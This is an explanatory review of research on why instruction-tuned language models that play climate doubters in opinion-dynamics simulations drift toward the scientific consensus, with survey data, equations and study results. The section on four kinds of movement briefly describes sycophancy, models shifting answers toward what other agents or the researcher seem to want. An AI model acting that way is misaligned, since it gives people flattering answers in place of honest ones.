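# Why instruction-tuned language models drift toward scientific consensus, and when this hampers simulating people who reject climate findings

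## Climate consensus, climate rejection and language models that play people

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write in the voice of almost anyone, and social scientists now use them as stand-ins for members of the public. A researcher describes a person's age, job, politics and opinions to the model, then has it fill in a survey or argue with other simulated people as that person would. When the person doubts climate change, the model often fails to stay in character. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, used ChatGPT to simulate ten Twitter users, all instructed to start out strongly convinced that global warming is a government conspiracy. The simulated users took turns writing and reading tweets. On a scale from −2 (firm disagreement with the conspiracy theory) to +2 (firm agreement),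 their average fell from +2 to −1.3.

Some replies contradicted themselves within a paragraph. In one, a simulated conspiracy believer professed firm belief in "the overwhelming scientific consensus that climate change is real", then said in the next sentence that this fitted its view of global warming as a government plot.

Consensus drift is the movement of an agent's expressed opinion from its assigned starting point toward what scientists agree on. This is a problem for anyone who wants to try out a climate campaign on simulated doubters, because a doubter who gives in after a few tweets makes almost any message look persuasive.

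### What climate scientists agree on

Scientific consensus means agreement among the researchers in a field. For climate, the standard wording comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses the published research. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements*, from its 2021 report, begin by stating that it is "unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land". The panel's previous report used the weaker phrase "extremely likely", which in IPCC usage meant 95 to 100% sure, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, a comparison of the two texts.

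Besides identifying the cause of warming, the panel concluded in 2021 that human-induced change already affects weather extremes in every region, that temperatures will keep rising until at least mid-century under every emissions scenario it considered, and that warming will pass 1.5°C and 2°C this century without deep cuts in emissions. On remedies, it said only that holding warming to any given level physically requires, at a minimum, net zero emissions of carbon dioxide. Whether a carbon tax is a good way to get there is a policy question that the consensus does not settle.

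The commonly cited consensus percentages come from counts of published papers and measure agreement on only one point, that humans are causing global warming. *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013), by John Cook and colleagues, covered 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. Of these, 66.4% took no position on the cause, 32.6% endorsed human causation, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% expressed uncertainty. Excluding the abstracts that took no position gives the well-known 97% (32.6 out of 33.6). Those abstracts could have hidden some dissent, so the team also asked researchers to rate the full text of their own papers. By these ratings, only 35.5% of papers took no position, and 97.2% of the rest endorsed human causation. Only 14% of the researchers contacted replied, which weakens this check but doesn't invalidate it.

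Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, repeated the exercise for papers published from 2012 to 2020. They drew 3,000 at random from a pool of 88,125, excluded 282 that were not about climate itself, and found four skeptical papers among the remaining 2,718. That gives a consensus of 99.85% (1 − 4/2,718) if papers that take no position count as agreeing. Lynas and colleagues argue that they should, because a researcher who doubted human causation would be unlikely to keep publishing studies of climate impacts without raising the matter. That argument is reasonable, but the older 97.1% figure leaves out papers that take no position, and the comparable figure here is 99.53%. The team then scored the whole pool for words typical of skeptical papers, such as "cosmic" and "rays", read the 1,000 highest-scoring abstracts, and found 28 that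 were skeptical.

### What people reject, and how many of them

Rejection of these findings takes several forms. An older scheme, which the 2025 review *Foundations of climate change denial* traces, separates denial of the trend, of its human cause, of its impacts and of the need for policy, with attacks on scientists' integrity as a later addition. Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, read thousands of paragraphs from conservative think tanks and contrarian blogs and arrived at five families of claims:

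1. Global warming is not happening.
2. Humans are not causing it.
3. Its effects are not bad.
4. The proposed solutions will not work.
5. Climate science, or climate scientists, cannot be trusted.

They trained a classifier on about 87,000 hand-labelled paragraphs, then ran it over 255,449 documents from 1998 to 2020. The first three families held steady or shrank as a share of the claims in recent years. After 2008, think tanks shifted to attacking solutions, while blogs gave most of their space throughout the period to attacking the science and scientists. These documents come from committed campaigners, most of them American, so they show which arguments circulate but are weak evidence of how many ordinary people accept them.

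Coan and colleagues concede that the fourth family, unlike the others, contains claims that many mainstream experts also make, such as that carbon capture is unproven. *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, which extends the scheme to speeches in the US Congress, revises this family because it was the least refined of the five. It is better to treat it separately and define climate rejection as denying or doubting that warming is happening, human-caused or serious, or that climate science can be trusted. A voter who accepts all of that but opposes a carbon tax does not reject climate science, and there are many such voters. In *World opinion in the face of climate change* (2025), an Ipsos survey for the French energy company EDF, 88% of Europeans accepted that the climate is changing, but only 37% supported the 2035 ban on combustion-engine vehicles.

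Four surveys address how common rejection is in this narrower sense. EDF's survey reached 23,500 people in 30 countries. Three polls from 2026 cover the United States: YouGov (2026) in February, Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026) in March, and *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), by climate communication researchers at Yale and George Mason universities, in April.

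| Survey | Humans are the cause | Nature, or not humans | No warming or no change | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US | 59% | 22% | 6% | – |
| Pew Research Center, US | 48% | 22% | 12% | 17% |
| Yale and George Mason, US | 59% | 27% | 16% | 16% |
| EDF, 30 countries | 63% | 27% | 10% | – |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Yale and George Mason ask separately whether warming is happening and what causes it, so their row adds up to more than 100. Pew's "no warming" group chose the answer that there is no solid evidence of warming. EDF's second and third figures must include people who were unsure, since its questions allowed that answer and the published shares leave no other room for them.

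Still, the forms of doubt rank in the same order everywhere. Doubt about the cause is the most common, and even among doubters only a minority deny that warming is happening. Those who deny it are often unsure. In a survey by Yale and George Mason, 16% of Americans said warming is not happening, but only 10% were "very" or "extremely" sure of it. The conspiracy theory in the ChatGPT experiment combines the first family of claims with an extreme version of the fifth, so it is an unusual belief for a real doubter. Outright acceptance is higher in western Europe than in America. YouGov found that 68 to 76% of people in each western European country it surveyed attributed the change to human activity.

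Americans' doubt about climate change closely follows party. Pew found that 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans think human activity is the main cause of warming. Among Republicans, 31% of those aged 65 and over see no solid evidence of warming, compared with 10% of those under 30. More schooling does not close the gap between the parties, since Republicans with a postgraduate degree are more likely to blame natural patterns than those with a high school diploma or less (48% against 29%). This fits with motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. A simulation that treats doubt as missing information will misrepresent these people.

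The remaining forms are harder to count. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports from Pew's data that more than half of Americans call climate change a very or moderately big problem, which leaves a large minority who do not. Few people anywhere expect to gain from it. In EDF's survey, 4% of respondents foresaw mainly positive consequences where they live, though another 29% foresaw a mixture. The nearest figure on trust in scientists is indirect. A quarter of Americans told Yale and George Mason that scientists disagree a lot about whether warming is happening, but a person can hold that mistaken belief without thinking scientists are dishonest.

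### How a model comes to play a person

Developers build a chatbot in stages. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. This produces a base model, which only continues text. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a probability distribution p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), which gives the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far. After "Can you come", the model gives "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one. After "Can you eat", the reverse is true. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats.

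A base model makes a poor assistant because it may well continue a question with three more questions. Developers therefore train it further. All of this later training is called post-training, and it produces an instruction-tuned model such as ChatGPT. In instruction tuning, developers show the model many requests paired with good responses. In learning from ratings, people or other models compare several answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. When the raters are people, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters tend to reward accuracy, which may partly explain why instruction-tuned models simulate climate skeptics poorly. Chuang and colleagues raised this possibility, but every model they used had been through RLHF, so they had no model without it for comparison.

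A persona is a description of a person for the model to play, and the way to present it depends on the type of model. Argyle and colleagues used the base model GPT-3 and wrote each persona as the beginning of a first-person text. One starts "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative", then gives the speaker's party, race, sex and income, and stops just before the speaker lists four words for Democrats. GPT-3 continued with "liberal, socialist, communist, atheist". The team then showed human judges lists from GPT-3 and from real people. The judges guessed "human" for 61.7% of the real lists and 61.2% of the artificial ones.

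Chuang and colleagues told a chatbot to "Role play this person" and gave it a profile. One profile describes Olivia Garcia, 34, Hispanic, a strong Democrat with a master's degree in sociology and a job at a nonprofit, who has a "Strongly Positive opinion" of whatever theory is under discussion. When the theory is that global warming is a hoax, a belief that is very rare among Democrats, the model has to reconcile her assigned opinion with a biography that suggests the opposite.

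Social scientists saw an obvious use for all this. Surveys and experiments with people are slow and expensive, and a model could try out a hypothesis first. Argyle and colleagues built what they called silicon samples, with one simulated subject for each real participant in large American surveys. Their method also corrects for the fact that people who write on the internet are not a fair cross-section of the public. If V is a vote and B a backstory, the predicted share of the vote is

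P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backstories.

A representative survey supplies P(B), the right mix of people, and the model supplies P(V | B), how a person of each kind would vote. Consensus drift is an error in P(V | B), so careful sampling cannot correct it. A silicon sample can contain the correct number of elderly conservatives and still have every one of them answer like a climate scientist. Argyle and colleagues were clear that good results on party politics do not justify using the model elsewhere, and that researchers have to test it again for each topic and each group.

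In studies of how opinions spread, simulated people need a memory of what they have heard as well as a persona. An agent is one copy of a model with its own persona and memory. The memory is usually a running text record that the program includes in each new request.

### Opinion as a number

Simulated opinion is older than language models. In a classic agent-based model, each agent is little more than a number o, its opinion, and messages are numbers too. When an agent receives a message x, a rule that the researcher has written changes its opinion. The simplest version is

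o(t+1) = o(t) + a(x − o(t)),

where a, between 0 and 1, sets how far the agent moves toward the message. Take the scale from +2 to −2 again and let a be 0.25. An agent at +2 that hears −2 moves to 2 + 0.25 × (−2 − 2) = 1. A second such message takes it to 0.25.

Under this rule, the new opinion always lies between the old one and the message. If agents report their opinions honestly, the group never leaves the range it started in. Ten agents who all begin at +2 hear only +2, so x − o is zero and they stay there. Modellers can add confirmation bias, the habit of giving more credit to what one already believes, by shrinking a when the message is far from the agent's own view. Groups then tend to split into clusters instead of settling on one opinion.

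Chuang and colleagues wanted to replace the equation with a language model because reducing an argument to a number loses much of its content. A tweet that appeals to distrust of government and one that cites a cold winter may both score +1, though a real reader would react to them differently. The simple equation also has no variables for a person's religion, job or schooling. But a language model is less transparent. When a classic model produces polarization, its maker can identify the term responsible, whereas a language model's rule for changing one's mind lies somewhere among billions of learned parameters, and no researcher chose it.

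### Four kinds of movement

Simulated doubters may change their answers because the model is pulled toward the science, but three other processes can look much the same. In convergence, agents become more alike, whether or not the opinion they end up sharing is true. In a retreat to neutral answers, they move toward the middle of the scale, with replies such as "there are many perspectives". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answers toward what the other party seems to believe or want.

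The starting positions help tell the processes apart. Suppose each process acts alone and at full strength, and the claim is again that global warming is a hoax.

| Process | Five agents start at +2, five at −2 | All ten start at +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus drift | All end near −2 | All end near −2 |
| Convergence | All end at one shared point, which could be anywhere between | All stay at +2 |
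| Retreat to neutral | All end near 0 | All end near 0 |
| Sycophancy toward other agents | Each moves toward whoever spoke last | All stay at +2 |

A unanimous group of doubters is a much better test of consensus drift than a divided group. If a divided group's average moves from 0 to −1, the cause could be drift or convergence that happened to favor one side. In a unanimous group, convergence and mutual flattery would leave the average where it started, and a retreat to neutrality would stop at zero. The average of Chuang and colleagues' unanimous group passed zero and reached −1.3, which only consensus drift would produce.

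One remaining rival explanation is that the model may have been flattering the researcher. The prompts repeatedly asked each agent for its "honest belief". If post-training has taught the model that people who ask for honesty want the accurate answer, sycophancy toward the researcher would produce the same results as drift toward the scientific consensus.

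## The experiment in which simulated groups moved toward the accepted science

Chuang and colleagues released their ChatGPT study in 2023 and published it in June 2024 in the proceedings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They wanted, among other things, to see whether confirmation bias would split language-model agents into clusters, as it does the agents in classic models. Opinions stayed more spread out when the prompts told agents to show confirmation bias. The runs without such prompts are the ones that matter for simulating climate doubters, and in those the groups moved toward the accepted facts.

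### One step of the simulation

In the main runs, ten agents interacted for 100 steps. Every agent ran on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Each step has the same five parts:

1. The program picks two agents at random, a writer and a reader.
2. The writer composes a tweet about the theory under discussion.
3. The reader sees the tweet as a post by a stranger and explains, step by step, what it now believes about the theory.
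4. A separate language model, FLAN-T5-XXL, scores that explanation from −2 (strongly against the theory) to +2 (strongly for it).
5. The program adds the tweet to the writer's memory, and both the tweet and the explanation to the reader's.

Only the reader's score can change at each step. With 100 steps and ten agents, each agent reads only about ten tweets over the whole run.

The team tried two kinds of memory. Cumulative memory keeps every tweet and reaction in order. With reflective memory, the program prompts the agent after each step to summarize its experience in a few sentences, then keeps only the summary.

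A second model, FLAN-T5-XXL, does the scoring because the agents' own ratings of their beliefs proved less reliable. To check it, three of the authors scored 100 reactions by hand. The model matched their majority vote 84% of the time, and only three of its scores were off by more than one point.

In classic models, people change their minds only in response to each other. Chuang and colleagues tried to enforce this with a prompt telling each agent that it was alone in a room and could rely only on its initial belief and the tweets it read. The prompt did stop agents from inventing outside information. The team found such inventions in 6 of 40 sampled tweets and reactions written without the prompt, such as a "fascinating article" about the shape of the Earth that did not exist, and found none when the prompt was used.

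But no prompt could remove what the model had learned in training. The paper includes five sample reactions to the theory that global warming is a hoax, one for each point on the scale, and four of them mention a consensus among scientists or experts. The personas don't mention one, so the idea must have come from the model, either directly or through another agent's tweet.

### Fifteen theories, each worded two ways

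The agents discussed 15 topics, each with an accepted answer. Five were scientific: whether the Earth is flat, whether Tyrannosaurus rex lived alongside humans, whether people can talk to the dead, whether palm reading predicts the future, and whether global warming is real. Five came from history, such as the moon landings, and five from common sense, such as whether fire is cold.

Each topic had a false framing and a true framing. For global warming, the false framing was the theory that warming is not real but a conspiracy by governments, and the true framing was that "global warming is a real phenomenon and global climate is rapidly growing warmer". The prompts called both theories "Theory XYZ" so that every topic had the same introduction.

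The scores measure agreement with the theory as worded, so the same score means opposite things under the two framings. A committed climate denier scores +2 under the false framing and −2 under the true one. If agents are moving toward the truth, their scores should fall under the false framing and rise under the true one. Running both is a sensible precaution, because a model that agreed with everything would look truthful if only the true framing were used.

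### Measuring where a group ends up

Chuang and colleagues summarize each run with two numbers. The bias, B, is the average opinion at the last step. The diversity, D, is the standard deviation of those opinions, a measure of how far apart they are. For N agents with final opinions o₁ to o_N,

B = (1/N) Σ oᵢ

D = √[Σ (oᵢ − B)² / (N − 1)].

Most runs began with a uniform spread of two agents at each of the five points. The opinions add up to zero, so B = 0. Their squares add up to 2 × (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) = 20, so D = √(20/9) = 1.49. The paper seems to divide by N instead of N − 1 in its results, so they should be compared with a starting value of √(20/10) = 1.41.

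"Bias" (B) here means only the group's average opinion, so describing a group takes both B and D. When B = 0, everyone is neutral if D = 0, but half the group is at each extreme if D = 2.

### Results from an evenly spread start

Across all 15 topics, the average final opinion was −1.33 under the false framing and +0.52 under the true framing. For the five science topics with cumulative memory, the averages were −1.70 and +0.60. The groups started at zero, so they moved toward the accepted answer in each case. Statistical tests across the topics confirmed that agents ended up more favorable to true statements than to false ones.

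The result was especially clear for global warming. With cumulative memory, all ten agents finished at −2 on the theory that warming is a hoax and at +2 on the theory that it is real. Reflective memory made almost no difference. One agent finished at −1 on the hoax theory, and the other nine finished at −2.

The averages over many topics, however, differ in size, at −1.33 under the false framing and 0.52 under the true framing. If the agents were drawn only toward the truth, the two should be equal in size and opposite in sign. The agents also seem to have leaned toward disagreeing with whatever the theory was. Suppose that the final average, B, combines a pull t toward the truth and a pull d toward disagreement. Under the false framing both pulls lower the score, so B = −t − d. Under the true framing they oppose each other, so B = t − d. Solving for both gives t = 0.93 and d = 0.41.

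This calculation is rough because it treats the two pulls as independent and ignores the ends of the scale. But the first version of the paper, which covered only the science topics, contains a direct example of the second pull. With reflective memory, agents rejected both the theory that palm reading can predict the future (−1.9) and the theory that it cannot (−1.3). An attraction to the truth would not produce both results. The label "Theory XYZ" may have made any claim sound dubious, or the negative wording may have confused the agents or the classifier.

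The team repeated the experiment with GPT-4, with the openly available model Vicuna-33B, and with a group of 20 agents over 200 steps. The last two columns below show the same calculation for each pair of results.

| Run | B, false framing | B, true framing | Pull toward truth | Pull toward disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 15 topics | −1.33 | +0.52 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5, science topics | −1.70 | +0.60 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
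| GPT-4, science topics | −1.48 | +1.00 | 1.24 | 0.24 |
| Vicuna-33B, 15 topics | −0.38 | +0.58 | 0.48 | −0.10 |
| GPT-3.5, global warming, 10 agents | −2.00 | +2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5, global warming, 20 agents | −1.80 | +1.65 | 1.73 | 0.08 |

On the science topics, GPT-4's agents drifted toward the truth about as strongly as GPT-3.5's and were less inclined to disagree. The team left out the other ten topics for GPT-4 because the science runs alone cost about $500. Vicuna's agents moved toward the truth only about half as far as GPT-3.5's and leaned slightly toward agreement. Vicuna ran only with reflective memory, which kept its prompts short enough for the available hardware. All three models, which date from 2023, therefore drifted toward the accepted science, though not equally strongly.

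Chuang and colleagues also ran two controls to test whether the shift required discussion. In one, the agents had personas and starting opinions but did not interact, and each reported its opinion ten times. In the other, the model had no persona and gave its own opinion ten times. Opinions leaned toward the accepted answer in both controls, so some agents must have abandoned the opinion in their prompt without any discussion. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025), a follow-up with pairs of agents, calls this attraction topic bias and separates it from the influence of the other agent.

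### Groups that start out unanimous

The team also ran the global warming discussion with groups whose initial opinions were skewed to one side. One was the unanimous group of hoax believers whose average fell from +2 to −1.3.

That group moved 3.3 of the 4 points from full denial to full acceptance. When all ten agents instead began at −2 on the theory that warming is real, the group moved only 0.8 points, ending at −1.2. All the agents in both groups denied global warming at the start, but only the first group had changed sides after 100 steps.

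Two dissenters were enough to change the second group's outcome. When eight agents started out rejecting the theory that warming is real and two accepted it, the group as a whole came to accept it. With that wording, GPT-3.5's agents apparently adopted the accepted view in large numbers only after it appeared in a tweet, whereas with the hoax wording they adopted it without anyone bringing it up.

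A general lean toward disagreement would help explain the gap, because it would speed up agents' move away from the hoax theory and slow their move toward the true one. But to explain the whole gap, the lean would have to be (3.3 − 0.8)/2 = 1.25 points, three times the average over all topics. The wordings also differ in how much an agent has to deny. Having a "strongly negative opinion" of a theory that warming is real and rapid is vaguer than believing in a worldwide conspiracy, and an agent might hold that opinion while doubting only the speed of the change. Chance may also have contributed to the gap, and Chuang and colleagues give no margin of error for these runs.

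Whatever the cause, the result rules out the strongest version of the paper's claim that the model's inclination toward truth is "robust against varying initial opinion distributions". Every group moved toward the accepted science, but how close each group gets to it depends on how the question is worded and on whether anyone in the group already accepts it.

Even the direction of movement is weaker evidence in the second case than in the first. A group that starts at −2 can only move up, and a shift toward neutral answers would also take it from −2 to −1.2. Scoring errors explain little of the movement. In the hand check, human raters scored 17 reactions −2, and the classifier gave the same score to all but one, which it scored −1.

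When a researcher tests a climate message on simulated people, the wording of their initial belief could decide the result. Those who believe warming is a hoax would give up that view without any message. If they instead began by rejecting the statement that warming is real, they would appear to hold their view firmly, and the same message might seem to fail.

### Weaknesses

The simulated doubters moved toward the facts, but the study has no human comparison group, so it cannot show that they moved more than real doubters would. People also influence each other, and ten real strangers exchanging tweets about a flat Earth might well move toward the facts too.

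Several members of the team later collected the missing data on other topics. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) put 2,788 Americans into 697 groups of four, had each group discuss one of 107 controversial statements, and then had language models play the same people. Each participant wrote posts, chatted with the other three in turn, and privately rated the statement on a six-point scale before and after. The standard deviation of private opinions fell by 0.10 in the human groups and by 0.34 in groups played by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta.

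One participant thought mainstream news organizations were doing a bad job, and still thought so at the end. The simulated version wrote of "a change of heart" and moved from strong disagreement to strong agreement. This is the same kind of collapse as in the climate runs, but on a question that science does not settle. The paper's example topics include angels, astrology and fasting but not climate change, so the human benchmark for climate doubters is still missing.

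The personas are another problem. All ten in the printed list have a university degree or are studying for one. The four who begin in favor of the theory are two Democrats and two moderates, while the only strong Republican begins strongly against it. On global warming, this reverses the real party divide, so clashes like the one in Olivia Garcia's profile may explain part of the drift. A fairer test would assign doubt to the kinds of people who usually hold it.

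The scoring also reduces each opinion to one number, as classic models do. An agent who stops believing in a conspiracy but still thinks warming is natural has replaced one form of climate rejection with another, but on the team's scale this could look like a full conversion to the science. A score of −2 doesn't show whether the agent rejected the hoax theory's denial of warming or its claim of a conspiracy.

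In the first version of the paper, the classifier's prompt mistakenly describes +2 as a strongly negative opinion, and all ten agents ended with a score of +1 for the theory that warming is real. In the final version, which has the correct label, all ten ended with +2. The wrong label is a plausible cause of the difference.

### Evidence from newer models

GPT-3.5 and the GPT-4 version in the study both date from 2023, and much more capable models have since replaced them. No one appears to have repeated the experiment on a climate topic with models from 2025 or 2026, so its numbers should not be applied to current systems.

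In the closest newer test, *To Manipulate or Not* (Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil, 2026) ran 480 two-agent debates of 20 rounds each on whether human activity or natural processes are the main cause of climate change. One agent argued an assigned position and the other had none. The question was worded in two ways, each used in half the debates. Both agents rated their own opinion from 0 (natural causes) to 6 (human causes). Agents told to argue for natural causes averaged 2.59 before the debate, close to the midpoint of 3. By the end they averaged 3.89, on the side of human causes.

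That looks like consensus drift, but accommodation could also explain it. The partners started at about 5.3, so an agent that merely moved toward its partner's view would have shifted the same way. Agents instructed to argue for human causes fell from 5.94 to 5.16, which fits accommodation better than attraction to the science. The results also varied greatly by model. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna argued the assigned position, its rating rose by about 1.2 points on average across all assigned positions, whichever model it faced. In the same role, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite hardly moved against another copy of itself (+0.07) and moved away from the science against Luna (−0.79).

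Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, came closer to the original group design, with ten agents and six models, but their main topic was subsidies for electric cars, a policy question with no scientific consensus to drift toward. They also corrected for agents that disagree with everything by having each agent rate six statements, three worded in each direction, so that uniform disagreement gives a score of zero.

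In a test of five of the models without any discussion, every agent given a firmly committed persona stayed on its assigned side for 20 rounds. In the 2023 control, by contrast, agents leaned toward the accepted answer even without interacting. Newer models may be better at keeping to a role, or a role may be easier to keep when neither side is factually wrong. The study cannot separate these explanations. Once discussion began, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agents remained in two distinct camps, while only 60% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 agents finished on the side they started on.

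Not all instruction-tuned models drift toward the truth. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) tested eight small open models on true, false and unsettled claims, none of them framed as a persona's belief. The false claims were popular myths, such as the three-second memory of goldfish. Dhayalkar measured how each model's stated confidence in a claim changed after input from another agent, then used those measurements to simulate groups of 10,000 agents. For four of the eight models, the groups ended up believing the false claims.

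With the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a single exchange between two agents raised their average confidence by 0.23 on true claims and 0.25 on false ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model agreed with claims whether they were true or false, whereas GPT-3.5 tended to disagree. Llama-3.1-8B did distinguish between them, with confidence rising by 0.19 on true claims and falling by 0.09 on false ones. In actual simulations of 12-agent groups, its confidence in false claims ended at 0.14, compared with 0.79 for Google's Gemma-3-4b.

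## How much of the movement comes from the model and how much from other agents

In the 2023 ChatGPT experiment, some agents gave up their assigned opinions without any discussion, so other agents cannot account for all of the movement. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, by Vincent Brockers, David Ehrlich and Viola Priesemann, measures their share by separating each shift of opinion into parts, using an equation with one term for the other agent and three for the model's own tendencies.

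### Four pulls on an opinion

The study uses the smallest possible group, two agents that are copies of the same model. They discuss a statement for five rounds, and their agreement with it can range from −2 to +2. In the first round, agent i, whose opinion is xᵢ, shifts on average by

Δxᵢ = α(xⱼ − xᵢ) + β_topic(b − xᵢ) + β_agree(2 − xᵢ) + β_anchor(x₁(0) − xᵢ).

Each term multiplies a strength by the distance to a position. The interaction term, α(xⱼ − xᵢ), is the classic rule with the partner's current opinion in place of the message. Topic bias pulls the agent's opinion toward b, a fixed position on the topic that the researchers estimate from the data and call the attractor. When they reverse the statement ("climate change is not an important issue to address"), b changes sign.

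Agreement bias pulls opinions toward +2, whatever the statement. A negative bias strength means the model tends to disagree. Anchoring affects only the agent that speaks second, pulling it toward x₁(0), its partner's initial opinion.

In later rounds each strength shrinks by its own factor e^(−t/τ), where t is the number of rounds completed and τ sets the speed of the decline. Actual shifts scatter around the predicted average, more widely when the model's answer is uncertain. Brockers and colleagues estimate the strengths by Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of plausible values for each strength and narrows that range to fit the observed shifts.

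### How two deniers can leave denial together

This example uses invented strengths to show the effect topic bias can have. Two agents both start at −2 on the statement that climate change is an important issue to address. The strengths α and β_topic start at 0.25 and 0.5 and halve after each round, and b is +2. The example omits agreement bias and anchoring.

| Round | Both agents start at | Pull from partner | Pull from topic bias | Both agents end at |
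|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.00 | 0 | 0.50 × 4.00 = 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.25 × 2.00 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.125 × 1.50 = 0.19 | 0.69 |

In the first round, each agent has read only a case for denial, yet both abandon denial. The two agents never differ, so neither pulls on the other at any point. Most of the movement happens immediately because the agents are then farthest from b and the pull toward b is strongest.

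Now suppose one agent starts at −2 and the other at +2. The denier moves up by 0.25 × 4 = 1 because of its partner and by 2 because of topic bias, which takes it to +1. The other agent moves down by 1 because of its partner and is not affected by topic bias, so it also ends at +1. Two thirds of the denier's movement came from the model, even though the result looks like a successful compromise between two people.

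In this equation, the two agents' pulls on each other are equal and opposite, so interaction can bring their opinions closer together but can't change the average. Under the equation, any drift in a pair's average toward the scientific consensus must therefore come from the model's own biases.

The split between the model's influence and that of other agents is partly a matter of definition. An agent may write a weak case for denial, or concede half the argument, and its partner may move as a result. The equation would count this movement as topic bias, even though the discussion caused it. Brockers and colleagues acknowledge that different mechanisms can produce similar patterns in the data. Topic bias is best read as the model's total pull, including the effect of what its copies write to each other.

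Agreement bias with a strength of 0.1 would move a denier at −2 up by another 0.4 in the first round. If the statement is instead that climate change is *not* important, the same denier starts at +2, where agreement bias has no effect. The team therefore measured every opinion with both wordings.

### What six models did

Another copy of the same model wrote a short monologue expressing each agent's opinion, and the program added it to that agent's instructions. The agents had no assigned age, political party or job. They exchanged three-sentence messages. After every round, the program measured how far each agent agreed with the statement by giving it a question with five options and averaging the options, weighted by their probabilities. The program did not add the question to the agent's memory.

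The discussions covered 12 topics: three with a scientific consensus (climate change, vaccination and the shape of the Earth), three social controversies, three philosophical questions and three matters of taste, such as whether pizza is better than sushi. The team ran 25 discussions on each topic for every pairing of the five possible starting opinions. The six models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, a version of Mixtral retrained to remove its alignment, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

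In all six, topic bias alone explained more of the variation in shifts than any other single term. Most of the movement came in the first round, and little changed after the second. Attractors for matters of taste lay near zero, while those for settled science generally lay toward the consensus, though some only mildly. For example, Qwen's attractor for the statement that the Earth is flat was −1.05, which corresponds to "disagree" rather than "strongly disagree".

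For climate change, the fitted values are more exact. The last column compares the two pulls in the first round over the same distance. It leaves out the retrained Mixtral, whose attractor was lower, at 1.26.

| Model | Default stance | Attractor | Topic bias compared with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.00 | 1.84 | About 5 times as strong |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.00 | 1.85 | About 6 times as strong |
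| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.69 | 1.88 | About 4 times as strong |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.00 | 1.99 | Weak, but interaction is near zero |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.88 | Undetermined | Near zero |

GPT-4o-mini and Grok shifted least overall. Averaged over the 12 topics, interaction tended to matter more than topic bias in these two models, partly because their biases were so small. But on climate, GPT-4o-mini showed no measurable interaction, and its small shift came mainly from topic bias. Averages over many topics are therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave on climate.

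With no persona, Grok agreed that climate change is important almost as strongly as the scale allows, but Grok agents that started with other views barely moved toward that position. Its attractor could lie anywhere from −1.6 to +2. A model can therefore favor the accepted view when asked directly and still play a denier for five rounds without drifting. The study cannot isolate the reason, because Grok differs from the other models in size, developer and training.

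Agreement bias was about as large as topic bias in Llama, close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok, and negative in Qwen. Anchoring was negative in every model except the retrained Mixtral, so the second speaker tended to move away from its partner's opening position. Anchoring alone had very little predictive power.

An average opinion can also hide what an agent would answer. When Llama or Qwen averaged close to zero, the probability was usually spread over several answers, so the same agent might agree on one run and disagree on the next. When Mixtral, GPT-4o-mini and Grok averaged close to zero, their answers were neutral.

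The fitted strengths leave out one part of the model's influence, because the equation starts from each agent's measured opinion rather than its intended one. For example, one Llama monologue that was meant to strongly oppose vaccination began with a statement that a conversational AI does not promote such views. The resulting agent scored +1.99 before the discussion started, so the fitted strengths don't include that change.

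The climate statement has its own weakness, because whether climate change is an important issue to address is partly a question of priorities. A person can accept that humans are warming the planet and still think other problems matter more. An attractor near +2 therefore reflects both agreement with the science and a judgment about what deserves attention.

### Taking the discussion away

Researchers using an equation can only infer what agents would have done alone. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues observed it directly by giving agents the same survey for 20 rounds, with and without discussion. When alone, agents with firmly committed personas kept to their assigned sides, but agents with milder personas changed their opinions. The table shows the standard deviation of each group's opinions on subsidies for electric cars, on a scale from −1 to +1. Every group started at 0.47.

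| Model | After 20 rounds alone | After 20 rounds of discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

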